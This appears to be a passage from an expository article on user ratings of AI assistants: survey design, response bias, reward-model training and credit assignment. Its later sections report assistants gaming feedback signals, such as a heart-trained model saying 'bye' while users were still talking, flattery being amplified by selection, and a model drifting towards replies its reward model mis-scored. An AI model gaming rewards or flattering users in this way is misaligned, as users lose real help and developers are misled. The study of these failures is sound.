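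Which rule to use depends on what the developer wants to know. Kahneman and colleagues argue that the total of what people feel during an experience is the proper measure of that experience, but that people generally choose what to repeat according to the evaluation they remember afterwards. By the same reasoning, a developer who wants to know how much trouble an assistant causes should look at the share of bad ratings and how long bad stretches last. A developer who wants to predict whether users will return might do better with a rule fitted to users' final judgements.

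Choosing between the rules requires a lot of data if most ratings are at the top of the scale. When a user answers "good" at every checkpoint, all four rules give a 3, so the conversation doesn't help identify which one best predicts the final judgement. With 80% "good" answers and four checkpoints, this would happen in 41% of conversations if the answers were independent, and in more if satisfied users tend to stay satisfied.

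### Whether being asked changes the answer

All of this assumes that rating a conversation doesn't alter it or the final judgement, but it might. A checkpoint interrupts the task. A user who tires of answering may tap "good" each time without thinking, which looks the same as steady satisfaction. Someone who has answered "good" three times may feel committed to a favourable final score, in addition to the pull of the previous answer described earlier. A user asked "How is this going?" after exchange 6 might check the totals, notice that they are wrong and ask for a repair sooner.

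Experiments outside conversation give conflicting evidence on whether giving ratings along the way changes the final judgement. In Hands and Avons's study, late faults no longer lowered overall ratings more than early ones when viewers rated picture quality continuously. Rating may have made viewers pay more attention to the early part of the clip, or given them a running opinion to report at the end. *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* reports that in Fredrickson and Kahneman's study, overall evaluations were similar whether or not people had given ratings during the films.

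The colonoscopy study also included 53 patients who gave no ratings during the procedure, while an observer estimated their discomfort every minute. The peak-end average of these estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' later judgements, compared with 0.67 for patients who rated their own pain. The link between peak, end and memory therefore doesn't depend on asking people for ratings, although asking could still have made the later judgements more or less severe.

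If checkpoints do remove the recency effect in conversations, a developer who looks only at the average rating might barely notice. Suppose 10% of conversations end with a failure and checkpoints raise the final ratings of those conversations by half a point. The overall average would rise by only 0.05 points. A comparison between an assistant that tends to fail early and one that tends to fail late could change much more.

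Experience sampling is closer to periodic rating than studies of films or medical procedures are. Participants report how they feel at intervals during their daily lives, and researchers compare these reports with a later summary. Scharbert and Back (2025) found that the size of peak and end effects depended on whether the later question was global or more specific. Answers to "How was this conversation?" and "How often did the assistant make mistakes?" might therefore relate differently to the ratings given along the way. However, reports in daily life are hours apart, so they provide little evidence about the effect of interrupting people every few minutes during a task.

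The dialogue studies can't show whether rating during a conversation changes the rating given at its end. In Smith and colleagues' single-chatbot evaluations, all raters gave ratings both during and after the conversation, so there was no comparison group that rated only at the end. In the two Alexa studies, users scored only the whole conversation, while outside raters scored the individual exchanges.

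A suitable experiment would plant the same failure early in some conversations and late in others, and show checkpoints to a random half of the users in each condition. If final scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, about 125 conversations in each of the four resulting groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a half-point change in the recency effect. Comparing how long users with and without checkpoints stay, and how many abandon the task, would show whether the interruptions cause harm that the ratings don't measure.

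## Ratings given by users of deployed assistants

The operator of a released product can keep interruptions rare by asking only a small sample of users for ratings. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, for example, shows the question "How is Claude doing this session?" in a random share of sessions.

### The Claude Code session survey

*We Dug Into Claude Code's Source Code*, a blog post by Agnost AI, which sells analytics for AI products, lists the possible answers as bad, fine and good. Users can also dismiss the question. The words "this session" refer to the conversation so far rather than the latest reply.

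Users and organisations can set the probability that the survey appears in an eligible session, from 0 to 1. If they don't, Anthropic sets the rate remotely. Claude Code doesn't receive these remote settings when it accesses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform or Microsoft Foundry, so it uses a built-in rate of 0.005, or one eligible session in 200.

Asking questions this rarely works for estimating average quality, but it requires many sessions. To estimate a share of "good" answers near 80% to within 5 percentage points, a company needs about 246 answers. If 10% of users answer when asked, collecting them takes about 492,000 eligible sessions at the built-in rate, or 24,600 if the company raises the probability of asking to 0.1.

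Anthropic stores only the user's selection, including "Dismiss", and calls the survey "a simple product satisfaction metric". After the rating, Claude Code may also ask whether Anthropic can look at the session transcript. If the user agrees, Claude Code removes API keys and tokens (access codes for online services) that match known patterns, then uploads the transcript and session log, including any source code in them. Anthropic keeps these for up to six months. It states that neither the ratings nor the shared transcripts can be used to train its models.

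Without a transcript, Anthropic can see from a "bad" rating that a user was unhappy but not why. Anthropic gets transcripts only from users who agreed to share them, and people working on confidential code will probably refuse more often. Failures that mostly affect such projects may therefore be hard to diagnose, even if they cause many "bad" ratings.

Some ratings may also have been accidental. Until Anthropic fixed a bug, the survey could record a single-digit reply as a rating if the user typed it immediately after Claude finished, so someone choosing option 2 from a list could have rated the session without meaning to.

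### Thumbs and stars

In many other products, the user initiates the rating. Unity's *Provide feedback in Assistant* describes "Good response" and "Poor response" buttons for individual replies, with an option to add a comment. Verdent, a coding assistant, lets users rate its latest reply from one to five stars. Those who give one to three stars can also select a type of problem.

| Product | What the user rates | Answers | What prompts the rating |
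|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code session survey | The session | Bad, fine, good | A question in a random sample of eligible sessions |
| Unity Assistant | One reply | Good, poor | The user's own decision |
| Verdent | The latest reply | One to five stars | The user's own decision |

The middle answer means different things in different products. Verdent asks users who give three stars what went wrong, so it treats the middle of its scale as a possible complaint. A Claude Code user who answers "fine" may mean that nothing went wrong or that the session was mediocre.

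Thumbs ratings and the session survey also have different rules about training. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company doesn't train on users' conversations in its commercial products by default, but it may do so if a user submits feedback with the thumbs buttons. Answering the session survey doesn't allow such training. OpenAI has used thumbs ratings in training, including for a version of GPT-4o that it withdrew in 2025.

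Rules about how companies use rated conversations can affect who gives ratings. Key Discussions' *Don’t even “Dismiss” the “How is Claude doing this session?” prompt* advises readers to ignore Claude Code's survey altogether, after its writer dismissed the survey and was thanked for the feedback. The writer, who pays for both OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, also never uses OpenAI's thumbs buttons because OpenAI's terms allow training on the whole conversation. Anthropic's documentation now says that dismissing the survey shares nothing else, but users who haven't read this may still avoid it.

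### How many users answer

Published response rates for rating buttons are very low. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant with thumbs buttons on every reply, for nine weeks. They rated about 200 of 36,000 exchanges (0.6%), or roughly one exchange for every two users, and about 120 of 6,300 conversations (2%).

In *UXBench* (2026), a sample of 40,000 sessions with AI assistants contained 65 dislikes, about one per 615 sessions. Users complained in words 199 times in the same sample. They also repeated or rephrased a request about 15,000 times, though someone who repeats a request may simply want another version of the answer.

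Operators can use the tone and wording of users' messages to learn about conversations that nobody rated. The Cider Chat researchers judged users' satisfaction from the tone of their next messages. They could do this for about 67% of conversations, since the rest contained only one user message. Only about 0.2% of exchanges were extremely negative and 0.03% extremely positive. Agnost AI reports that Claude Code flags prompts containing words such as "terrible" and "useless". A flagged prompt may not be a complaint about the assistant, since a programmer may be calling their own code terrible.

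*Feedback by Design* (2026) looked at why people seldom give feedback to conversational agents. One participant said it was hard to explain why a reply is wrong, and some people restarted the conversation instead of correcting it. Rating buttons remove the need to explain, but their low rates of use suggest that effort isn't the only obstacle. Users also get little immediate benefit from rating a reply.

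Much higher feedback rates are possible when people have agreed to take part in a study. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) describes a trial in which 11 participants submitted 96 feedback forms for 111 conversations, a rate of 86.5%. The true rate may be higher, because participants gave feedback once per completed analysis and an analysis could span several conversations. Individual participants' rates ranged from 67% to 100%.

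None of these figures shows how many people answer a question that appears in the middle of a conversation. An organisation that uses Claude Code can measure this for its own staff, because the software can log when the survey appears and when someone responds, with an identifier that links the two events (Anthropic documents both). The organisation should count dismissals separately, since they are also recorded as selections but give no opinion of the session.

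### Who answers

A low response rate does little harm if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to answer. It widens the margin of error but does not bias the average. The more serious problem is selective response, in which users' satisfaction affects whether they answer, because this can bias the average.

Suppose 80 of 100 users are satisfied. If 10% of the satisfied users and 30% of the dissatisfied ones answer, the operator gets eight positive answers and six negative ones. Only 57% are positive. In general:

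positive share = s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

Here s is the share of users who are satisfied, a is the response rate among satisfied users, and b is the rate among dissatisfied users. For a given s, only the ratio of a to b affects the result, so halving both rates still gives 57%, while swapping the two rates gives 92%.

A larger sample doesn't correct this error. With 100,000 users, the same response rates produce 14,000 answers and a margin of error of 0.8 percentage points. The operator would have a precise estimate of 57%, but the correct figure would still be 80%.

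It is unclear whether ratings from real users skew positive or negative. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* warned that optional ratings come disproportionately from conversations that went well. But *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages and explained that users often leave once they are satisfied. That figure covers remarks such as "thank you", not button presses. Dissatisfied users can also leave without commenting, so a lack of feedback is hard to interpret.

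An operator who assumes nothing about the people who didn't answer can give only a range for overall satisfaction. In the example, eight of the 100 users are known to be satisfied and six dissatisfied, so the share who are satisfied could be anywhere from 8% to 94%. The width of the range equals the share of users who didn't answer. It would be about 98 percentage points for Cider Chat's conversations and at most 13.5 for the genomics trial. The extremes are unlikely, but an estimate from a 2% response rate still relies heavily on guesses about everyone else.

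Claude Code picks sessions at random for its survey, so the users it asks are representative of those with eligible sessions, unlike users who choose to press a thumbs button. But users still choose whether to answer the survey, which can bias the ratings. The operator can compare the sessions of users who answered with those of users who did not, for instance in length or number of errors, and give more weight to answers from underrepresented kinds of session. This removes the bias only if satisfied and dissatisfied users with similar sessions are equally likely to answer.

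Changes in satisfaction are easier to measure than its level, provided response habits stay the same. If satisfaction in the example falls from 80% to 75%, the positive share of ratings falls from 57% to 50%, which is the right direction but exaggerates the drop. But if satisfied users grow tired of the question and their response rate drops from 10% to 8%, the positive share falls from 57% to 52% with no change in satisfaction. Running the old and new versions of an assistant at the same time guards against such shifts, unless the new version itself changes who answers.

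Benenson objects in *Introducing* that users never see the combined results of Anthropic's survey, so they can't tell whether Claude is performing worse than usual on a given day. He built Code Canary, which asks developers after each session whether the agent completed the task, how good the code was and how many corrections it needed, and publishes the results. A prompt after every session should miss fewer conversations than a thumbs button. However, developers choose whether to install Code Canary, and those who already suspect that their assistant is getting worse may be especially likely to do so.

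### Scores from the Alexa Prize

In *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, Liang, Zou and Yu examined conversations between Amazon customers and Gunrock, the chatbot that won the 2018 Alexa Prize, Amazon's competition for university teams. After each conversation, customers rated from one to five how likely they were to talk to the chatbot again. The researchers selected 3,608 conversations about films, each ten exchanges long.

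| Score | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 386 | 10.7% |
| 2 | 404 | 11.2% |
| 3 | 566 | 15.7% |
| 4 | 664 | 18.4% |
| 5 | 1,588 | 44.0% |

The average rating is 3.74, with a margin of error of about 0.05. If two versions of the chatbot each received this many ratings, with a similar spread, a developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.09 points between their averages. Large samples make this precision possible because the errors of individual customers mostly cancel out.

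User ratings don't help to distinguish among the 1,588 conversations that scored 5. Liang and colleagues cite a 2018 report by the Alexa team (Venkatesh and others), which found that users who gave several conversations the same score still had a clear order of preference among them. Collecting more scores from users who give a 5 to both good and better conversations would not show which ones they preferred.

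The scores were also a poor guide to individual conversations. An expert reviewed 50 conversations that customers had scored 5 and gave 27 of them 4 or less. This is weaker evidence that customers were too generous than it appears, because the researchers had picked only top scores, so the expert could disagree only by scoring lower. An expert who gave 5s at random, as often as the customers did, would have given 4 or less to about 28 of the 50. A careful expert with stricter standards could also have produced this result, so it isn't enough on its own to tell whether the expert and the customers simply used the scale differently.

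Comparing pairs of conversations avoids this problem, because a strict expert can still rank two conversations in the same order as a generous customer. Two researchers judged which conversation in each of about 400 pairs would make them more likely to return. One had spent over a year on an Alexa Prize team, working mainly on user ratings. They agreed closely (kappa 0.83) and discarded pairs they couldn't decide on. In about a third of the remaining pairs, their choice contradicted the customers' scores.

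| Gap between the two customers' scores | Pairs in which the experts preferred the lower-scored conversation |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 45% |
| 2 points | 38.3% |
| 3 points | 22.0% |
| 4 points | 15.7% |

When two customers' scores differed by one point, the experts' preferences contradicted the scores about half the time, as random choices would. An engineer who compared a conversation rated 4 with one rated 5 to find out what had gone wrong would therefore often study the wrong conversation. Even when one customer gave a 1 and another gave a 5, the experts preferred the conversation rated 1 in about one pair in six.

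This was a demanding test because all the conversations involved the same chatbot, topic and length, so they probably differed less than conversations with a working assistant and a broken one would. Most pairs also combined scores from two different customers, so part of the disagreement may come from one customer rating more generously than the other.

Some scores are hard to explain by generosity alone. In one conversation, the chatbot failed twice to understand that the user was talking about the Harry Potter films, changed the subject to superheroes, and then asked for the name of the film again. The user said "stop i gotta go" and gave it a 5. The user may have been trying to be polite, or Alexa may have misheard the number.

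### Cleaning noisy ratings

Liang and colleagues tried to recover useful information from these scores with a model that compares two conversations and predicts which one experts would prefer. They trained it in three stages.

In the first stage, which used no ratings, the researchers made two damaged copies of each conversation. They replaced a user message with a random message in one copy and did the same to a chatbot message in the other. They then trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to distinguish real conversations from damaged ones. This taught the model to represent each conversation as a list of numbers, so that conversations that flowed in similar ways had similar numbers.

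In the second stage, they replaced each customer's score with the average score of the 50 most similar conversations. If the errors in those scores are independent, averaging reduces the random error by a factor of about seven. They then trained the model to predict which conversation in a pair had the higher average.

The third stage removed ratings that made the model worse. For this the researchers used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members according to what each contributes. Here the members are the N ratings, and the winnings are how well a set of ratings predicts the experts' choices:

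value of rating i = (1/N) · Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(N − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S of the other ratings. The term v(S) measures how well the ratings in S predict the experts' choices on 200 pairs, and C(N − 1, |S|) is the number of possible sets of the same size as S. A rating that usually makes predictions worse has a negative value. Trying every set would be impossible with thousands of ratings, so the researchers used a simpler model that predicts from similar conversations. With this model, they could calculate the exact values without trying every set, which took less than five seconds. This stage also identified the Harry Potter rating as harmful.

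The researchers tested the model and several simpler versions on 203 other pairs that the experts had judged:

| Training method | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|
| Raw scores, predicting each score | 64.0% |
| Raw scores, predicting the better of two | 73.0% |
| The same, with the 200 expert pairs added | 74.9% |
| First stage only | 62.0% |
| First and third stages | 78.8% |
| First and second stages | 83.7% |
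| All three stages | 89.2% |

With 203 pairs, the 89.2% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The comparison with 74.9% is the most informative because both models had access to the same 200 expert judgements. Using those judgements to find bad ratings, together with the first two stages, worked much better than adding them to the training data. An operator with thousands of cheap ratings could therefore get much more from them by paying experts for a few hundred comparisons.

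But the model was tested on how well it matched the experts, and the third stage kept the ratings that improved that match. Where customers and experts disagreed because of taste rather than error, this stage removed some customers' real preferences. For example, ratings from a customer who liked Gunrock's abrupt changes of subject would look like noise.

Customers rated how likely they were to talk to the chatbot again, so an operator with usage records could test whether the cleaned scores are better than the raw ones at predicting who returns. Liang and colleagues did not report such a test. It would cover only the customers who gave ratings, so it couldn't show whether the model also works for the many who never answer.

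## Training assistants on ratings

Liang and colleagues used their cleaned Alexa ratings to judge finished conversations. Developers can also use ratings to train the assistant, usually through a reward model that learns to predict how people would judge a reply. The developer must decide what the reward model should predict and which replies each rating should count towards.

### Predicting a rating

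Training adjusts a reward model to reduce its average loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from people's answers. The simplest method is regression, which predicts the rating as a number:

loss = (predicted rating − actual rating)²

If bad, fine and good are scored 1, 2 and 3, a prediction of 2.6 has a squared error of 0.16 when the user answers "good" and 2.56 when the user answers "bad". The model minimizes this error by predicting the average rating for each kind of reply. This method therefore treats the steps between answers as equal, and a "fine" from a harsh user the same as a "fine" from a generous one.

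An ordinal model drops both assumptions by giving each rater their own thresholds. It uses the threshold model described earlier, with the reward model's score s in place of true quality:

P(rater j gives answer k) = Φ((βⱼₖ − s) / σ) − Φ((βⱼ,ₖ₋₁ − s) / σ)

loss = −log P(the answer that rater j gave)

Here βⱼₖ is rater j's threshold between answer k and the next one up. Suppose a generous rater rates replies "fine" if they fall between −1.5 and −0.8, and a harsh rater does so if they fall between −0.5 and 0.5. A "fine" pulls the model's score for the reply towards the middle of the rater's band, which is −1.15 for the generous rater and 0 for the harsh one.

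The thresholds are hard to set because they have to come from the same ratings, and a developer often can't tell from those whether a user is generous or had a good conversation. The developer can start by assuming that each new user resembles the average rater, and rely less on that assumption as the user gives more ratings.

A pairwise loss needs no thresholds. The rater picks the better of two replies to the same message, and the model learns to give that reply the higher score:

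loss = log(1 + e^−(score of chosen reply − score of rejected reply))

The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.31 if the chosen reply scores one point higher, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would leave the loss unchanged. A rater's general leniency also cancels out, as in any side-by-side choice.

Bai and others at Anthropic (2022) collected comparisons of this kind by having crowd workers talk to a model and choose between two replies at each turn. A user who rates a session every few exchanges sees only one reply to each message. The developer could compare the same user's "good" at exchange 3 with their "bad" at exchange 6, but the later request may have been harder.

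*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared regression and pairwise training on the same prompts and replies. Annotators saw two replies to a prompt, scored each from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, and then said which was better and by how much. The researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a model must pick the better of two replies.

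| Training method | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Pairwise loss | 91.5 |
| Pairwise loss, with strong preferences counting up to three times as much | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then the weighted pairwise loss | 93.7 |

Further adjusting the last model's weights raised its score to 94.1. The gap between 93.0 and 92.7 is too small to show that either kind of training is better, but combining the two did best. Comparisons added some detail, since annotators consistently preferred one reply in 45.5% of cases where two replies had the same helpfulness score.

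The result makes ratings look somewhat better than it should, because the annotators could see both replies when they scored each one, while users in a live conversation have no second reply to compare against. Wang and colleagues also filtered the comparisons heavily, keeping only the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropping pairs on which even those three were far apart. This raised weighted kappa from 0.49 to 0.84, but it would have raised kappa even if annotators had answered at random, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how reliable the annotators were.

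Judgements made during a conversation may also be harder to learn from. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's final reward model predicted 75% of annotators' choices when they had read a finished conversation history, but only 65% when they were chatting themselves. Reward models also became outdated quickly. One trained on data up to September 2024 predicted 50% of the October choices from live chats, no better than guessing. Adding the October data to its training raised this to 64%.

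### Which reply earned the rating

When a rating covers several replies, training has to decide how much each one contributed, which is known as the credit assignment problem. In the spreadsheet conversation, suppose the question covers everything since the last checkpoint and the user answers "bad" after exchange 6. Count "bad" as −1, "fine" as 0 and "good" as +1. The developer could divide the −1 in at least three ways:

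| Exchange | What the assistant did | All to the latest reply | Equal shares | Guided by the user's next message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Worked well | 0 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 5 | Broke the formula | 0 | −0.33 | −0.67 |
| 6 | Left it broken | −1 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Assigning the whole penalty to the latest reply leaves the mistake at exchange 5 unpenalised. If the assistant had admitted at exchange 6 that it couldn't find the fault, training would discourage that admission instead of the mistake. Dividing the penalty equally penalises the good work at exchange 4. The last column, which assumes that the user complained strongly after exchange 5 and more mildly after exchange 6, comes closest to what happened.

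Giving each reply an equal share of a rating is less unfair over many conversations than it looks in one. Replies like the one at exchange 4 mostly appear in stretches that users rate "good", so their average reward stays positive. However, the model needs more data. If a rating reflects the average quality of three replies that vary independently, and its reliability is 0.30, each reply accounts for only 0.10 of the variance in ratings. The model would then need about three times as many ratings as it would if each rating covered a single reply.

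Asking users to rate the conversation so far creates a different problem. In the earlier table, the user answered good, fine, fine, good. Training directly on these answers would give the repair at exchange 7 only a "fine", because the user still remembered the broken formula. Training on the change between ratings gives −1 to exchanges 4 to 6, nothing to exchanges 7 to 9 and +1 to exchanges 10 to 12, so the reward for the repair goes to replies three to five exchanges later.

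Rewarding only the end of a conversation makes this worse. In GRPO, a widely used training method, the assistant attempts the same task several times, and training compares each attempt with the group:

advantage = (reward for this attempt − group average) / group standard deviation

Every reply in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the spreadsheet conversation ends with a "good" rating and the other attempts score lower, training reinforces the reply that broke the formula as much as the one that fixed it.

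Comparing alternative replies at each point would solve this in principle, but *MICA* (2026), a study of emotional-support dialogue, points out that each alternative leads to a different conversation. Four alternatives at each of 12 exchanges would produce about 17 million conversations. *MICA* instead combines immediate rewards for each reply with a measure of how the rest of the conversation went. *EIBench* (2026) takes its rewards from a simulated user whose emotional state changes after every reply.

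*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the user's next message as evidence about what the assistant has just done. The researchers trained agents that talk to simulated users and operate software tools. One version learned only from whether the task succeeded, while the other also received credit based on the user's reactions. Adding this credit improved results by 5.9 percentage points for a model with 8 billion parameters and by 10.2 points for one with 14 billion, averaged over three training runs and nine kinds of task.

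That is good evidence that the timing of a complaint is useful information, at least when users react as the simulated ones did. Real users often say nothing, and when a user thanks the assistant for a spreadsheet with a month's rent missing, the faulty reply would get extra credit. Zhao and colleagues could correct for this because they also checked whether the task succeeded, but a developer with only ratings could not.

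None of these studies trained an assistant on ratings that real people gave every few exchanges. The closest evidence comes from training on scores for whole conversations and on reactions to single replies.

### What unreliable ratings cost

Many training methods pick out the highest-scoring replies and make the assistant more likely to write something similar. Picking by a noisy score also picks out lucky errors. Suppose a developer has one rating for each of 16 replies and keeps the reply with the highest. The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If the ratings have reliability r, then, measured in standard deviations of true quality:

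apparent quality of the winner = 1.77 / √r

true quality of the winner = 1.77 · √r

With a reliability of 0.30, the winning reply looks 3.2 standard deviations better than average but is only about 0.97 better, so most of its apparent lead is error. The table also includes the averages of three and ten raters, with reliabilities taken from the earlier Spearman–Brown example.

| Raters for each reply | Reliability | Apparent quality of the winner | True quality of the winner |
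|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 3.22 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 2.35 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 1.96 | 1.59 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

But having ten raters score each of 16 replies takes 160 ratings. If a developer can collect only 16, the top-rated reply has a true quality of 0.97 whether the developer rates 16 replies once each or eight replies twice each. Rating four replies four times each lowers that to 0.82. Adding replies can therefore help as much as adding raters, even when the ratings are unreliable.

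These figures assume a scale with unlimited points. On a three-point scale where 80% of ratings are "good", about 13 of the 16 replies would tie for first place. A developer who picked one of them at random would gain only 0.19 standard deviations of true quality, so training on such ratings mainly teaches the assistant to avoid its worst replies.

A reward model improves on single ratings because it learns from many, and random errors in opposite directions cancel. Nie and colleagues tested how much random error matters by having three annotators judge each pair of replies. They trained one reward model on pairs that all three agreed about, one on every annotator's judgement, and one on a single judgement per pair chosen at random. Including unreliable judgements in the training data hardly reduced accuracy. On a test of unanimous pairs, the three models were right 70.9%, 70.6% and 71.0%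 of the time, respectively, compared with 66.8% before training.

The same judgements were a poor test of whether training had worked. When the researchers tested the models against one randomly chosen annotator per pair, accuracy was between 58.9% and 60.2%, and the untrained model scored 59.0%. Training had improved the models, but a developer relying on this test would have missed it. Unanimous pairs are probably also easier, so the 71% probably overstates how well the models do on ordinary pairs.

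An error that raters share doesn't cancel. Suppose everyone's rating rises with quality and, half as strongly, with flattery:

rating = quality + 0.5 · flattery + random error

With enough ratings, the reward model learns this formula without the random error, but more ratings won't remove the 0.5 weight on flattery. If quality and flattery vary independently and by the same amount, the best-scoring of 16 replies is 1.58 standard deviations above average in quality and 0.79 above average in flattery. The best-scoring of 1,000 is 1.45 above average in flattery. Without the bias, the best of 16 would be 1.77 above average in quality, so the loss of quality is fairly small. Most of the damage comes from the flattery, which grows with every further round of selection.

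### Telephone systems that learned from callers

Researchers were training telephone systems on callers' opinions well before chat assistants became common. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) describes one such system, which gave information about restaurants in Cambridge. Paid callers received a task, such as finding the phone number and address of an expensive English restaurant. Afterwards they said whether they had found all the information they were looking for. The system earned 20 points for a success and lost one for each turn.

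Callers often forgot part of the task and reported success anyway, or answered carelessly. The researchers therefore put a statistical model between the callers and the training. It turned each conversation into a list of 64 numbers, d, and estimated the chance that a caller would report success:

P(success) = Φ(f(d))

Similar conversations get similar values of f, and an extra term allows for random error in the answers. This is a two-answer version of the threshold model, with the same threshold for all callers. After a short initial period in which it asked more often, the system asked for a caller's opinion only when the estimated chance of success was between 15% and 85%. Otherwise it used its own estimate.

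Su and colleagues compared this with three other sources of reward, training three systems with each.

| Source of the reward | Callers reporting success, conversations 400–500 | Callers reporting success, conversations 500–850 |
|---|---|---|
| Callers' answers, only when a check of the task agreed | 85.0% | – |
| A network trained on simulated conversations | 89.0% | – |
| Callers' answers | 90.7% | 87.1% |
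| The model that allows for error | 91.7% | 90.9% |

Only the last difference, between 87.1% and 90.9%, clearly favours the new model over training directly on callers' answers. The new model also needed only about 150 answers for each system, instead of 850. An assistant that asked "How is this going?" only when it was unsure could spare users many interruptions in the same way, but the answers would no longer represent the assistant's average quality.

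However, when the system relied on its own estimate, the model identified only 52% of the 204 conversations that callers considered failures. It rewarded the rest as successes. The study also measured success by the callers' reports, the same unreliable answers that the model was meant to correct.

Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, replaced callers' answers with predicted Interaction Quality, the outside raters' score from 1 to 5. The reward was:

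reward = 5 · (predicted score at the end − 1) − number of turns

A neural network learned to predict the score from the 200 bus calls annotated by Schmitt and colleagues' raters. Ultes then used its predictions to train systems for hotels, restaurants and laptops on simulated users. He compared these with systems rewarded with 20 points for completing the task. The table shows averages over five such systems.

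| Simulated rate of misunderstanding | Task success, trained on success | Task success, trained on predicted quality | Predicted quality, trained on success | Predicted quality, trained on predicted quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 98% | 3.31 | 3.48 |
| 15% | 92% | 91% | 3.02 | 3.20 |
| 30% | 83% | 82% | 2.78 | 2.97 |

A reward based on bus calls worked nearly as well in other subjects as one based on whether the task had succeeded, which a real operator usually doesn't know. The improvement in quality is less convincing, because the network that measured it had also supplied the reward. The systems could have learned to score higher with the network without becoming more pleasant to talk to. The network could also have produced a score after every exchange, which could have helped with credit assignment, but the reward used only its final prediction.

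Ultes also measured how much earlier tests had overstated the accuracy of such predictions because parts of the same call appeared in both the training and test data. Averaged over the five points of the scale, the network identified 75% of scores correctly when calls were split this way and 54% when each call was kept in only one of the two sets.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's assistant on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. They trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart, and combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then gave three versions of the assistant to randomly assigned users, with at least a million prompts per version.

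| Weight on hearts | Change in share of replies with a heart | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they leave, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The assistant learned to say goodbye, and the version trained with the most weight on hearts sometimes did so at every turn while the user was still talking. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

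However, the goodbyes explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. If a "bye" really doubles the chance of a heart, raising the share of replies that contain one from 0.7% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the increase probably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues noticed throughout.

Only about one reply in 1,000 got a heart, so a 28% increase meant about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The researchers' significance test treated every prompt as independent, but some users presumably sent many prompts and gave hearts freely. This makes the result for the 0.1 weight (p = 0.034) doubtful, though the 28% increase is probably still significant.

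The reward model predicted hearts very reliably. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, none trained on hearts, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts. But hearts were not a valid measure of helpfulness. Part of the problem was that the training data counted every reply without a heart as a negative example. Most satisfied users never react, so the model learned when people tend to react as well as what they like. Treating unanswered checkpoints as "bad" would cause the same problem.

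Nie and colleagues found similar biases with thumbs-up reactions. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the answer that followed, so models trained on these reactions ranked long answers above useful clarifying questions. This is a credit assignment error, even though each reaction was attached to a single reply. The models also gave too much weight to how pleased the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. The researchers decided not to use the models directly in reinforcement learning, only to help choose among candidate replies for the training data.

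Meta's main reward models for its characters, trained on paid annotators' choices, could also mislead. A reward model based on users' conversations rated the twelfth version's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, but one based on internal test conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In a seven-day test with real users, people chatted 2.9% less. The team concluded that training had pushed the assistant towards replies that the reward model could not score properly, and from then on treated a win rate above 65% as a warning.

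### Complaints and praise in users' own words

Feedback that users write in their messages needs no buttons. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for it in two large collections of real conversations. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. They then used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback automatically and trained two small open models on the results. The table shows GPT-4's scores for one of them, Vicuna 7B, on short questions (MT-Bench) and on longer, harder ones (WildBench). Where two figures are given, there is one for each collection.

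| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Original replies, labelled by users' praise or complaints | 6.09 / 6.15 | 21.3 / 24.3 |
| New replies by GPT-4o-mini, ignoring the complaint | 6.53 / 6.38 | 28.7 / 28.0 |
| New replies by GPT-4o-mini, taking the complaint into account | 6.68 / 6.86 | 24.5 / 23.4 |

Training the model only on whether users were pleased barely changed its performance on the short questions and made it worse on the hard ones. Training it on what users had complained about improved its performance on the short questions but also made it worse on the hard ones. The other model, Mistral 7B, gained more from praise and complaints alone, particularly with one of the two collections.

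Errors in the labels may explain much of this. Liu and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's labels against their own labels for complete conversations. Of the messages it had marked as feedback, 39% contained none, and it had missed 64% of the real feedback. The method also assumes that feedback always refers to the latest reply, which the researchers admit is sometimes wrong.

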